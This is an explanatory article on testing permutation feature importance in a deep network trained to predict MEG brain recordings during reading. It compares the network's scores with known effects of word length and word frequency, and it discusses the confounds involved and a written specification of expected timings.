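# Testing permutation feature importance in deep networks against known brain responses to reading

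## The test in outline

Permutation feature importance measures how much a trained machine-learning model relies on each of its inputs. The analyst shuffles the values of one input, or feature, across the examples and runs the model again. If the predictions get much worse, the model relied on that feature. The method requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can apply it to deep neural networks, which have too many parameters to read one by one.

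The importance score is easy to compute but hard to check. A prediction can be compared with what actually happened, but usually nobody knows which inputs a network trained on real data relies on. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to removing a feature, because another value has to replace it and the altered example may resemble nothing in the training data. Human judgement can't fill this gap in knowledge. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps for image classifiers, points out that a network may recognise a bird partly by its background, so a map that highlights only the bird could be wrong.

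One solution is to invent the data, so that the researcher knows which features determine the answer. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that a network trained on such data may still ignore some of those features. They built images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both mattered, and trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on them while ignoring the centre. They therefore set the network's weights by hand as well, so that they knew which features it used, but they warn that evaluating only on hand-built networks might give biased results.

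The reading test keeps the real data and the trained network, and uses a subject that other research already partly explains. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how the brain responds to long and short words, and to common and rare ones. In *Deep Recurrent Encoder*, Chehab, Défossez and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the brain recordings of 99 people as they read. They then checked whether permutation importance showed the effects of word length and word frequency at the same times, and over the same parts of the head, as earlier work had.

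### Recording people as they read

The recordings come from a public dataset that Schoffelen, Oostenveld and colleagues collected from Dutch speakers, half reading and half listening (*A 204-subject multimodal neuroimaging dataset to study language processing*, 2019). The readers saw one word at a time in the middle of a screen. Each word stayed up for at least 300 milliseconds, followed by an empty screen for another 300. Half of the sequences were ordinary sentences and half were scrambled word lists. A yes-or-no question followed one sequence in five, to check that people were paying attention. Each reader saw about 2,700 words over about an hour.

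Meanwhile, sensors around the head recorded the brain's magnetic fields using magnetoencephalography (MEG). Currents in nerve cells produce these fields. *Brain Functional Connectivity Through Phase Coupling of Neuronal Oscillations* reports that they are about a millionth as strong as the Earth's, so the scanner stands in a magnetically shielded room. Hari and Parkkonen (2015) explain in *The brain timewise* that tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons have to be active together before a sensor picks up anything. MEG records the timing of this activity to the millisecond. Each sensor yields one continuous trace, and Chehab and colleagues had 273 traces per reader. Analysts count time from word onset, the instant a word appears, so "150 ms" means 150 milliseconds after that.

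The response to a single word is practically invisible in such a trace. Chehab and colleagues put the noise at about ten times the size of the response. Researchers usually cut the trace into stretches, line them up by word onset and average them. The average, called the evoked response, keeps whatever the brain does at the same delay after every word, while most of the rest cancels out. If the noise is independent from word to word, it shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so it is as large as the response after 100 words and a fifth as large after 2,500. Better models have not removed the problem. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction, from brain signal to word, with 723 participants who include the same 99 readers. They found that averaging a decoder's predictions over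 repeated words doubled its accuracy in most of their datasets.

Averages also give the simplest measure of a word length effect, the difference between the average response to long words and the average response to short ones. Two problems distort this measure. The next word often arrives before the response to the last one has died away, so the responses overlap. Long words also tend to be rare, so the difference partly reflects how common the words are.

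### Predicting the recording from the words

An encoding model is a model that predicts the brain recording from features of the stimulus. The standard linear version is the temporal receptive field model, or TRF. Crosse, Di Liberto and colleagues (2016), in *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, write it like this:

$$r(t,n)=\sum_{\tau} w(\tau,n)\,s(t-\tau)+\varepsilon(t,n)$$

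Here *r(t, n)* is the signal at sensor *n* at time *t*, and *s* is a feature of the stimulus, such as the number of letters in the word on the screen (zero when the screen is empty). The weight *w(τ, n)* is how much one extra unit of that feature changes the signal at sensor *n* after a delay of *τ*. The last term, *ε*, is the part of the signal that the model does not explain. Fitting the model means finding the weights that minimize the squared error.

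The predicted signal at any moment is the sum of what every recent word still contributes, so the fit can separate responses that overlap in time. Each feature has its own set of weights, and the features' contributions are added together. Chehab and colleagues used four features: word length, word frequency on a logarithmic scale, and two markers for the first and last word of a sequence. To judge a model, they correlated its predictions with the real signal on words held out of training.

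Plotting a TRF's weights for word length against delay at each sensor shows when and where length makes a difference in the model. However, a TRF assumes that the brain responds linearly. The Deep Recurrent Encoder, the nonlinear network named in the 2021 paper's title, drops that assumption and also takes in brain activity from just before the word. It has no comparable set of weights to plot, so the test uses permutation importance instead. This method shuffles word length across words, runs the predictions again, and measures how far the correlation falls at each sensor and each moment.

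### Two questions about one score

Suppose word length gets a high importance score at the back of the head, 150 ms after word onset. The score could support the claim that the network uses word length to predict the signal there. If the network does, the score is faithful, whether or not the network models the brain correctly. The score could also support the claim that people's brains respond to word length at that place and time. In that case, it is evidence of a real dependency, which exists independently of any network.

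Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe one case where an explanation should be faithful to the model and one where it should be faithful to the data. In the first, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant, who wants to know what to change. The applicant has to get past this model, whether or not it is a good one. In the second, a cancer biologist wants to know which genes govern the response to a drug. The model is only a tool for finding them, and a different one would do as well. Chen and colleagues tried two versions of the same kind of score on both problems. The version that ignores correlations between features was better at lowering an applicant's predicted risk of default, while the version that takes them into account recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that the researchers had used to generate the drug response.

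The two questions can therefore have different answers for a single score.

| | Score agrees with the real dependency | Score disagrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Score is faithful** | The network has learned the brain's response to word length, and the score reports it. | The network has learned a wrong relation, and the score correctly reports that. |
| **Score is not faithful** | The score has little to do with the network but matches the textbook anyway. | The score is wrong about the network and about the brain. |

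The reading experiment itself provides an example for the top right cell. Schoffelen and colleagues set the time each word stayed on the screen largely by its number of letters. A network could therefore use word length to predict the brain's response to the word's disappearance. A high score for length would then be faithful to the network, but it would be a mistake to interpret it as a response to the letters. No word disappeared before 300 ms, so its disappearance could explain importance for length at 500 ms but not a peak at 150 ms.

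A feature can get a positive importance score even when it is unrelated to the target. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two identical features, *x₁* and *x₂*, and a target *y* that is independent of both. All three have variance 1, and the model predicts *x₁ − x₂*. On unshuffled data the model always predicts zero, and its mean squared error is 1. When *x₁* is shuffled, the two features no longer cancel and the error rises to 3, so *x₁* gets an importance of 2. This score correctly reflects that *x₁* appears in the model's formula, but *x₁* carries no information about *y*.

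Even a good model can give importance to a feature that the outcome doesn't depend on. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure and not on age, where blood pressure drifts up or down with age. A sensible model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age receives importance. The paper lists permutation importance among the methods that behave this way.

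A score of zero does not prove that a dependency is absent, since the model may have failed to learn it. Chehab and colleagues trained their models to match the signal's amplitude at each instant, and a quick check suggested that none of the models had learned changes in the strength of brain rhythms whose phase varies from word to word. If word frequency affected only the strength of such a rhythm, its importance score would be close to zero even if the brain responded strongly.

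For the bottom left cell, the best-known cases come from image recognition, where a saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and found that the maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed almost the same. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. They were convincing because people expect to see the outline of a bird highlighted. The reading test could mislead in a similar way if a faulty script correlated word length with the *recorded* signal and never ran the network. Because the word length effect is in the recordings, the script would find it in the right place for any network, trained or not.

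### What agreement can show

The reading test checks whether the importance scores agree with what is already known about the brain. It cannot directly show whether the scores are faithful to the network, so it always tests the network and the scores together. If the scores match a known effect, the most likely explanation is that the network learned the effect and the scores reflect it. A mismatch is harder to interpret because the network may not have learned the effect, the scores may misrepresent what it learned, or the expectation may have been wrong. Other evidence can narrow this down. Poor predictions on new words would point to the network. If a temporal response function (TRF) fitted to the same recordings shows the effect in its weights, the effect is in the data and the problem lies with the network or the scores.

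Detailed expectations make a lucky match less likely. A score that merely tracked signal strength might place the effect of word length correctly, but it would probably place the effect of word frequency there too, even though the two effects should appear at different times and over different parts of the head. Detail does not protect against the faulty script, however, because that script would reproduce every effect in the recordings. Catching that error requires a control, such as running the same script on an untrained network. Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that passing their own test does not show that a method is faithful across the class of models it is meant for, although failing shows that it is not.

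The test also examines only global scores. Permutation importance as used here describes the network's behaviour over many inputs. Even the correlation at one sensor and one moment is computed over many words, and the published scores are averages over words and readers. A local attribution, by contrast, explains one prediction. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients in critical care will survive. A global method gives age one score for the whole model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. The reading test therefore cannot show whether the network used word length when the word was *papegaai* (parrot). A network might use word frequency only for nouns, and the global score would combine nouns with all other words. Saliency maps are local, so good results for permutation importance on this test are not evidence that saliency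 maps are accurate.

Someone running the test, or judging a published one, would go through it in this order:

1. Write down the expected effects before seeing any scores: when the responses to word length and word frequency should appear, over which part of the head, and in which direction.
2. Train the network on part of the recordings and check that it predicts the rest.
3. Compute the importance of each feature at each sensor and moment, and compare the results with the expectations.
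4. Deal with the correlation between word length and word frequency, which is −0.48 in this task. Plain shuffling pairs lengths and frequencies that rarely occur together in real words.
5. Add controls that a wrong method would fail, including features whose correct importance is zero.
6. Decide how much a pass says about other inputs, above all those whose effect on the brain nobody yet knows.

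## Writing down the expected effects of word length and word frequency

The reading test compares importance scores with effects reported in earlier brain research, so mistakes in that research become mistakes in the test. If the research puts the start of the response to word frequency at 400 ms, but in people it starts at 150 ms, then a network that learned the early response would look wrong, and so would a score that showed it. Researchers also have to write down the expected effects before they compute the scores, because someone who has already seen a peak at 150 ms can probably find a paper that predicts one.

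Chehab and colleagues state the effects they expected in one sentence of their methods section. They expected word length to affect sensors at the back of the head from about 100 ms after word onset, and word frequency to affect sensors towards the front, mainly on the left, from about 400 ms. The sentence gives no end time, direction or margin of error for either effect, and they published it together with the results.

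The general idea is older, though. A year earlier, King, Charton and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminating the Influence of Correlated Factors from Multivariate Observations*, applied a linear method to MEG recordings of 102 readers and described length and frequency as factors "known to cause early and late brain responses respectively". King is also the senior author of the paper on the network, so his group expected this order before it had any importance scores. The figures of 100 and 400 ms still need checking against other people's work.

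### An early response to length

Much of the older evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp with the same millisecond timing as MEG. Researchers call the evoked response in EEG an event-related potential (ERP).

Reichle and Reingold (2013), in *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link*, reviewed ERP and MEG experiments to find out whether the brain recognises a word quickly enough to decide when the eyes should move on. In the four experiments that compared long and short words, the difference first became statistically reliable at 80–125, 90–100, 90–120 and 60–120 ms, so the effect may start a little earlier. Experiments with checkerboards, faces and discs suggest that a signal takes roughly 47 to 73 ms to travel from the eyes to the cortex, so the response to length begins soon after the word reaches the brain. It is safe to expect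 a length effect from about 100 ms.

It is less clear which property of a long word the brain responds to. A longer word has more letters, but it is also wider, contains more ink and usually has more speech sounds. *How long is long?* (Moitra, Chacón and Stockall, 2024) separated some of these properties by using Bangla (Bengali). Its script combines characters into larger units called *akśar*, which Bangla speakers treat as the letters of a word. The word *klantô* (tired) has six speech sounds, five characters and two *akśar*. Twenty-four native speakers in an MEG scanner decided whether each of 304 strings was a real word. The regression included all three counts, along with the word's width in pixels, its brightness and the visual complexity of its characters.

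Of the three counts, only the number of characters had a significant effect. It correlated positively with activity in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, from 120 to 192 ms, and negatively with activity at the tip of the left temporal lobe at almost the same time. In a follow-up test in the fusiform region, however, the number of speech sounds passed the usual threshold for significance, though only for 12 ms, while the number of characters reached only about *p* = 0.10. The study is therefore better evidence for the expected timing of the length effect than for which unit of length matters.

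The Dutch recordings also cannot show whether the brain is responding to the number of letters in a word or to the word's width on the screen, because Schoffelen and colleagues used a monospaced font, in which every letter takes up the same width. This matters to a neuroscientist but has little effect on the test, which measures whether the network uses the number of letters, since the network receives that number but not the width.

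### When frequency starts to matter

The evidence on frequency is much less consistent. Larionova and Martynova (2022), in *Frequency Effects on Spelling Error Recognition*, note that reported timings differ widely even between similar experiments. Faísca, Reis and Araújo (2019), in *Early Brain Sensitivity to Word Frequency and Lexicality*, looked for an effect in the first 250 ms but found none until about 300 ms. The table gives the time at which each experiment first found a difference between common and rare words.

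| First effect of frequency | What people did | Signal | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–120 ms | Decided whether strings of letters were words | ERP | Reichle and Reingold |
| 132–164 ms | Decided whether strings of letters were words | ERP | Reichle and Reingold |
| 150–190 ms | Decided whether strings of letters were words | ERP | Reichle and Reingold |
| 120–170 ms for short words, 225–250 ms for long ones | Picked out new words after memorising a list | MEG | Larionova and Martynova |
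| 132–192 ms | Read word by word | ERP | Reichle and Reingold |
| 140–200 ms | Read sentences | ERP | Reichle and Reingold |
| About 300 ms | Read words aloud, or watched for repeated words | ERP | Faísca and colleagues |
| None between 70 and 210 ms | Decided whether strings of characters were words | MEG | Moitra and colleagues |

Differences in word length and task may explain some of this spread. In the MEG experiment with the memorised list, short words had three or four letters and long words had five to seven, so a couple of extra letters delayed the effect by about 100 ms. Larionova and Martynova cite an experiment in which frequency had an effect at 120 ms when people categorised words by meaning, but not until 200 ms when they categorised the same words by colour.

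The two late or missing effects are hard to generalise from. Faísca and colleagues tested 39 Portuguese readers on common words that occurred 125 times per million on average and rare words that occurred 0.7 times, so a weak contrast can't explain the missing early effect. But some of the words had as many as nine letters, and common and rare words came in separate blocks, so readers may have adjusted to the kind of word they were about to see. In the Bangla experiment, half of the strings were invented words, and Moitra and colleagues gave them all the same near-zero frequency. This left much less variation in frequency with which to detect an effect.

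The Dutch readers saw one word at a time and read for meaning, so the two reading experiments in the table are the closest match. Both found an effect before 200 ms, but neither rules out a larger one later. In one experiment where people judged letter strings, common and rare words differed at 150–190 ms and again at 320–360 ms. Many studies also find that rare words produce a larger N400, a slow ERP wave between about 300 and 600 ms that researchers associate with a word's meaning. The frequency effect therefore seems to start well before 400 ms, although "from 400 ms" looks like a good description of when it is large.

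### Frequency in the same recordings

The best evidence for this test comes from the same public dataset, MOUS (Mother of Unification Studies). In *Lexical Frequency and Sentence Context Influence the Brain's Response to Single Words*, Huizeling, Arana and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 99 of the 102 MOUS readers with linear encoding models to find out whether word frequency still affects the brain's response when the reader can partly predict the next word.

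They kept only the nouns, adjectives and verbs, which make up 55% of the words. They used the sensor readings to estimate activity in small patches of cortex, and tested 184 patches in regions linked to language and meaning. They also aligned the readers with one another, because brains differ in shape and timing. For each patch, they combined the signal with copies shifted by up to 50 ms in either direction, choosing the combination that made readers' responses to the same words as similar as possible.

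Then they fitted two models for each reader, patch and moment. The full model predicted the signal from five properties of the word:

- its length;
- the logarithm of its frequency;
- its position in the sequence;
- its surprisal, which is high when the word is unlikely after the previous two;
- its entropy, which is high when many different words could come next.

The reduced model had everything except frequency. Both were ridge regressions, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights so that the model fits less of the noise. Huizeling and colleagues fitted them on four fifths of the words, tested them on the remaining fifth, and compared the errors:

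$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat{y}_{\text{full}})^2}{\sum (y-\hat{y}_{\text{reduced}})^2}$$

Here *y* is the recorded signal and *ŷ* is a model's prediction. If frequency lowers the squared error from 100 to 98, *R²* is 0.02. This measures only what frequency adds to the prediction beyond length and the other predictors. If frequency carries no information, *R²* is around zero or slightly negative, because the full model has one more weight that can fit noise. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the predictors 50 times and refitted the models each time.

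Word frequency improved the predictions throughout the period Huizeling and colleagues analysed, from 0 to 600 ms. The effect began in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, and in the lower part of both temporal lobes. It spread to the rear and middle of the left temporal lobe before 250 ms, and then to the left frontal lobe and the front of the left temporal lobe. It peaked at about 400 ms in left temporal and frontal cortex. The results for ordinary sentences and scrambled lists were nearly the same, and in a direct comparison they differed significantly at only one moment in one patch of cortex.

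The early part of the effect could have been a response to common letter combinations, since common words tend to contain them. When the analysis was repeated with the frequencies of letter pairs and triplets as extra predictors, the effect covered fewer patches at the back of the brain but was still present in visual cortex at around 100 ms.

The earliest part of the response cannot be caused by the word, because at 0 ms the word had only just appeared and nothing about it could have reached the cortex. The alignment is a likely cause, since combining shifted signals can move a response at 50 ms back to 0. The researchers also filtered out everything above 20 Hz, which blurs sharp changes in time. Earlier words may also have contributed, since in ordinary sentences they affect which words come next. These explanations are inferences, but they are reason enough not to use this analysis to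 date the start of the response to within a few tens of milliseconds.

It can still rule out a start at 400 ms. In the upper and middle parts of the left temporal lobe, frequency had an effect from 183 ms in sentences and from 267 ms in lists, and a shift of 50 ms would not move either onset to 400 ms. In the recordings plotted by Chehab and colleagues, the average responses to common and rare words also differed significantly, starting at about 200 ms. They did not hold word length constant in that comparison, so length may account for part of the difference. The expected peak is therefore well supported, but the expected onset is at least 100 ms too late.

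### Limits of the linear result as an answer key

A network's importance scores need not match this linear result in every detail. Chehab and colleagues used all the words, including articles, pronouns and prepositions. These are mostly short and very common, and the brain may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to their frequency. A frequency score could also reflect that difference. Recomputing the score on nouns, adjectives and verbs alone would make the comparison fairer.

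Their network also had no measure of surprisal. Rare words are usually surprising, and Huizeling and colleagues found that surprisal had its own effect, which also peaked at 400 ms in temporal and frontal cortex. A network given only word frequency can use it as a substitute for surprisal. The peak at 400 ms should appear either way, but "frequency" in the answer key has to cover both frequency and whatever follows from it, including surprisal.

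Predictability may also change the effect. Huizeling and colleagues discuss an earlier MEG study by Fruchter and colleagues that used word pairs such as "stainless steel". Once the researchers had accounted for how predictable the second word was, its frequency explained nothing more about the brain response after the word appeared. The MOUS sentences were not designed to be so predictable, and half of the sequences were scrambled, so this is less of a worry here than it would be in a test on stock phrases.

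The direction of the effect is less certain than its timing. Most ERP studies find larger responses to rare words, although Larionova and Martynova mention an exception in which people searched long words for a letter. Huizeling and colleagues could not determine the direction in the MOUS data because their predictors were too strongly correlated to interpret the individual weights with much confidence.

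Eisenhauer, Gonzalez Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Individual word representations dissociate from linguistic context*, did estimate directions from the same dataset, which also contains functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a measure of changes in blood oxygen. In most regions the fMRI signal was stronger for rarer words and for shorter ones. In MEG they found the opposite directions, which would mean more activity for common words. They measured signal power rather than the averaged response, so this doesn't directly contradict the ERP studies, but it is a reason not to fail a network over the direction of its frequency effect.

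They also arranged the regions of the cortex on a scale from those that handle sensation and movement to those that combine many kinds of information, and found that the effects of both length and frequency were stronger towards the sensory end. This fits the expected effect of length, but fits less easily with a frequency effect that peaks in temporal and frontal cortex. It would therefore be rash to require the largest frequency effect to be at the front of the head.

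Huizeling and colleagues located their effects in the cortex, while the importance scores refer to sensors outside the head, which adds some further uncertainty. The type of sensor used for MOUS picks up a current most strongly a little to either side of it, not directly above it. A source in the left temporal lobe can therefore produce its largest signal over neighbouring regions, so a prediction for the sensors should be about as precise as "left front and side".

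The key and the test use the same recordings. Huizeling and colleagues have shown that the frequency effect is in these data, so if a network's scores miss it, the reason is not that the effect is absent. But agreement between the scores and the linear models is not independent evidence about the brain, because a quirk of these recordings would affect both. Independent evidence has to come from other laboratories' experiments, which support an early response to length and a late response to frequency more firmly than any exact timing.

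### How long each word stayed on the screen

One such quirk is the display time, which grew with word length. Schoffelen and colleagues wanted the written sentences to keep roughly the same pace as spoken versions, so they calculated the display time of each word, in milliseconds, from a recording of the sentence:

$$\text{display time}=\frac{\text{letters in the word}}{\text{letters in the sentence}}\times(\text{spoken duration}+2000-150\times\text{number of words})$$

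Any result below 300 ms became 300 ms. The average was 351 ms and the longest was 1,400 ms.

One of their sentences begins *Het aardige vrouwtje gaf Henk* and has 14 words and 69 letters. If the spoken version lasted 4,240 ms (chosen here for simple arithmetic), the part in brackets would come to 4,140 ms, or 60 ms per letter. *Papegaai* (parrot), with eight letters, would then stay up for 480 ms and *gekocht* (bought), with seven, for 420 ms. The formula would give *Henk* only 240 ms, so the minimum raises it to 300 ms, the same as *zak* (bag). Every word of five letters or fewer in this sentence would stay up for 300 ms.

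Eisenhauer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between word length and display time in this dataset. They considered this too high to put both in one model, so they ran their analyses twice, once with length and once with display time. For properties other than length, they interpreted a result only if it held both times.

Each word stays on screen for at least 300 ms, so differences in display time can't explain an effect of word length at 150 ms. They should start to confound length effects at about 350 ms, because short words disappear before long ones and the disappearance takes around 50 ms to affect the cortex. This onset is inferred from the timing, and no one has measured it.

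The same problem affects the frequency effect at the time when it should peak. Common words are often short, and many of them vanish at 300 ms. If the visual response to a disappearance takes as long as the response to length, it will arrive at around 400 to 450 ms, when many rare words are still on the screen. Common and rare words would then differ at about 400 ms even if the brain did not respond to frequency. The two explanations can be told apart mainly by location. A response to a disappearing word should be strongest over visual cortex at the back of the head, so importance for frequency at the left front and side is better evidence of a frequency effect than importance at the back.

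Chehab and colleagues fed the network each feature as a signal that lasts only as long as the word is on the screen. The network can therefore detect the word's disappearance directly and has less need to infer it from the number of letters. It could still use length, particularly to anticipate when the word will disappear.

The empty screen between words kept the next word from appearing before 600 ms. After that, word length also affects when the response to the next word begins. An apparent effect of length can also come from the previous word, whose response may not have died away. In ordinary sentences, long nouns often follow short articles, so a word's length gives the network information about the word before it. Scrambling the words breaks most of this pattern. If the effect of length at 150 ms is just as strong in the scrambled lists, the previous word is unlikely to explain it.

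### A written specification

This evidence is enough to write a specification for the MOUS recordings that is stricter than "early" and "late" without claiming more than is known. The specification first has to define length as the number of letters in a word, and frequency as the logarithm of how often the word occurs in a Dutch corpus. It should name the corpus, because studies of these recordings have used different ones. An effect is present if the feature's importance is reliably above zero across readers, after correcting for the number of sensors and time points tested.

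| Feature | Time after word onset | Sensors | Expected result | Tolerance | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100–200 ms | Back of the head | Importance above zero, with its highest point before 300 ms falling in this window | 20 ms at either end | Failure |
| Length | After 300 ms | All | No prediction | None needed | Not scored |
| Frequency | 100–300 ms | All | No prediction | None needed | Not scored |
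| Frequency | About 400 ms | Left front and side | Importance above zero, with its highest point near this time | 100 ms either way | Failure |
| Frequency | About 400 ms | Left compared with right | Higher on the left | Equal is acceptable | Failure only if the right is clearly higher |
| Length and frequency | Before 50 ms | All | Close to zero | Slight blurring from filters | Look for an error |

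The window for length includes the Bangla result and the later part of the range in which older experiments first detected an effect. It can be fairly narrow because the studies agree. The window for frequency is wider because the N400 is a broad wave and the linear analysis of these recordings blurred its timing. The comparison between left and right is reasonable for this group because all the readers were right-handed and most right-handed people depend mostly on the left hemisphere for language, but it would be a poor requirement for a single reader.

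Because frequency is unscored between 100 and 300 ms, a faulty method could produce false importance there without being detected. But published experiments support both an effect and no effect in that period, so a rule either way would mark some correct networks as wrong. The rule in the last row is also deliberately mild. A word cannot affect the cortex before 50 ms, yet Huizeling and colleagues found an apparent effect of frequency at 0 ms in a careful analysis. Early importance therefore calls for a check of the filters and the alignment before concluding that the score is wrong.

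The table has no column for direction because permutation importance has no sign. The correlation falls when someone shuffles a feature the network uses, whether that feature raises or lowers the signal. To check direction, one would give the network the same words with higher and lower values of one feature and compare the signals it predicts. For length, the specification could require a larger predicted response to longer words at the back of the head between 100 and 200 ms. If the network doesn't predict this, the result should prompt a closer look and not count as a failure, because in the Bangla study the correlation was positive in one region and negative in another. For frequency, the specification should only record the direction.

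This specification would be a fair test of a new network, or of a different importance score computed on the same recordings, provided that nobody adjusts the windows after seeing the results. It can't be a blind test of the original network, because Chehab and colleagues have already published peaks at about 150 and 400 ms, and anyone writing the table today could know that both fall inside the specified windows.

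## Training a network to predict the recordings

A network can predict MEG recordings fairly well while learning very little about words, because the signal at one moment depends partly on the signal just before it. The Deep Recurrent Encoder (DRE) receives both the properties of the words and a stretch of earlier brain activity, so its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it has learned the effects of word length and frequency.

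### From word features to a predicted signal

Chehab and colleagues cut the recordings into one segment per word, starting 500 ms before the word appears. Each segment has 120 time points a second, about 8 ms apart. At each point the DRE receives the same four word features as the TRF, and these stay constant while the word is on the screen. *Henk* is shown for 300 ms, so its length feature is 4 for 36 points. *Papegaai* is shown for 480 ms, as worked out earlier, so its length feature is 8 for about 58 points.

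The DRE also receives the first 333 ms of the segment's MEG, which ends 167 ms before the word appears, and has to predict the rest. If the previous word was shown for 300 ms, it appeared 600 ms before the current one. The MEG input then covers 100 to 433 ms after the previous word appeared, when the brain is responding to that word's length and frequency.

The last input is a vector for each reader, a list of numbers learned during training along with the rest of the network. The sensors record the same brain response differently depending on the shape of the reader's brain and the position of the head. The vector lets a single network learn what the 99 readers have in common and still adjust its predictions to each one. Someone whose recordings were not in the training data has no vector, so the DRE can't predict that person's signal without further training.

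The network processes these inputs in three stages. First, convolutional layers slide small sets of weights along the segment, combining neighbouring time points into a shorter sequence. Two recurrent layers then process this sequence in order. Finally, transposed convolutions expand the result to the original number of time points and produce a predicted value for each sensor.

The recurrent layers are of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). Each one keeps a set of memory values and updates them at every step:

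$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here *c* is a memory value, *g* is new content, and *f* and *i* are "gates" between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. If *f* stays at 0.9, about 35% of a memory is left after ten steps. A linear recurrent model would keep the same fraction whatever the input. An LSTM calculates its gates from the current input and its previous output, so the effect of a word can depend on the brain activity that came before it. The second layer takes the first layer's output as its input.

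Longer words stay on screen longer, so even the frequency input carries some information about length. The network can't use this information at 150 ms, though, because it processes the input forward in time. Its convolutions may include a few later time points, but too few to show when the word will disappear.

Chehab and colleagues trained the network to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and recorded signals. The best prediction by this measure is the average of all the signals that follow the same inputs. Training therefore resembles averaging recordings to get an evoked response, but the network can also learn from words that are similar but not identical.

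They used 70% of the segments (about 191,000) for training, 10% (about 27,000) for validation and 20% (about 53,000) for testing. After each pass through the training data, they measured the error on the validation segments and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. They used the test segments only to measure that version's accuracy.

### Where the three-fold gain comes from

Chehab and colleagues compared the DRE with linear models and with reduced versions of itself. The correlations in the table are averages over readers, sensors and time points.

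| Model | Word features | Earlier MEG | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal receptive field model (TRF) | Yes | No | 0.064 |
| DRE without earlier MEG | Yes | No | 0.077 |
| Linear recurrent model | Yes | Yes | 0.10 |
| DRE | Yes | Yes | 0.20 |

The paper's abstract describes a three-fold improvement over classic linear methods, which matches the increase from 0.064 to 0.20. Most of that improvement depends on giving the model earlier MEG. When both models receive only the words, the DRE beats the TRF by 0.013, or about 20%. The large gain also requires a deep network, since the linear recurrent model receives earlier MEG too and reaches only half the DRE's correlation.

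The noise in the recordings points the same way. If the noise is ten times as large as the response to a word, even a perfect prediction of the response would have a correlation of only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+10^2}}\approx 0.10$$

with the recorded signal. This is a rough ceiling, since the noise differs between sensors and moments. Still, both models without earlier MEG are below it and the full DRE is at twice that level. To get there, the DRE must be predicting some of what an analyst of word responses would call noise, such as slow drifts and rhythms that were already under way.

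The figure of 0.077 comes from a separate network. According to the instructions published with the code, *deepmeg recurrent encoder*, the researchers trained each reduced version separately, including those without the convolutions or the reader vectors. The figure therefore shows how much a network can learn from words alone, which may differ from how much the full DRE relies on them. Chehab and colleagues did not report results for a network with earlier MEG and no word features, so the published correlations do not show how much the words add once earlier MEG is available.

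This matters for the importance scores because shuffling word length leaves the earlier MEG intact. Suppose words account for 0.6% of the variance in the signal and earlier MEG for a separate 3.4%. A network that predicts both parts perfectly has a correlation of √0.04, or 0.20. If shuffling replaces the part of its prediction due to words with an unrelated signal of the same size, the correlation falls to 0.17, a loss of 0.03. A network that predicts only the part due to words starts at √0.006, or 0.077, and falls to zero. Both networks predict the part due to words equally well, but the second one's importance score is more than twice as high.

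A network can therefore learn a word effect well and still get a low score in the DRE, and scores from networks with different inputs are hard to compare. For the same reason, the scores could distort the timing of word effects within one network. The most recent of the earlier MEG is 317 ms old at 150 ms after word onset and 567 ms old at 400 ms, so it probably helps the prediction less at 400 ms. A word effect of the same size would then get a higher score at 400 ms than at 150 ms.

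### Brain rhythms before the word

Earlier MEG also allows the DRE to learn how the brain's response to a word depends on the alpha rhythm before it, which the linear models can't express. Alpha is a brain rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second, often strongest at the back of the head. Chehab and colleagues divided the trials according to the alpha rhythm before the word and found that the brain's response to the word differed between the groups. When they divided the models' predictions in the same way, only the DRE reproduced the difference.

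A linear model adds the contributions of earlier MEG and the word, so the word adds the same amount whatever the state of the rhythm. A nonlinear model that receives only the stimulus predicts the same response every time the stimulus is repeated, whereas real responses vary. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) points out this limitation in simple encoders and describes models that forecast brain activity from past activity, with the stimulus as an additional input. The DRE is a model of this kind.

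The alpha result is good evidence that the network learned a real interaction, but it doesn't test permutation importance, because the researchers compared averages without shuffling anything. The result also concerns the response to words in general, so the effects of word length and frequency might not change with alpha. A single importance score combines all the trials, so it would hide any such change. Computing a separate score for each alpha group could reveal it.

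In this interaction, the rhythm comes before the word and is part of the network's input. The changes in rhythm strength that none of the models seem to have learned are different because they happen after a word, and the network would have to predict them.

### Networks that work from brain to word

Recent deep-learning research on reading has mostly tried to identify words from brain recordings rather than predict the recordings. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) notes that most studies relating brain activity to the internal states of language models use linear encoding models. Its own deep network is a decoder, which takes a recording from 19 EEG electrodes and is trained to pick out the word the person was reading. *HDND* (2026) also retrieves words from brain recordings, and its test data include the Dutch readers.

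*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) uses a convolutional network to turn a short stretch of EEG into 256 numbers, and a separate pathway to turn a language model's representation of the text into another 256. Training brings matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To test the decoder, the researchers compare each EEG prediction with the candidates from 512 validation trials and record how high the correct word ranks.

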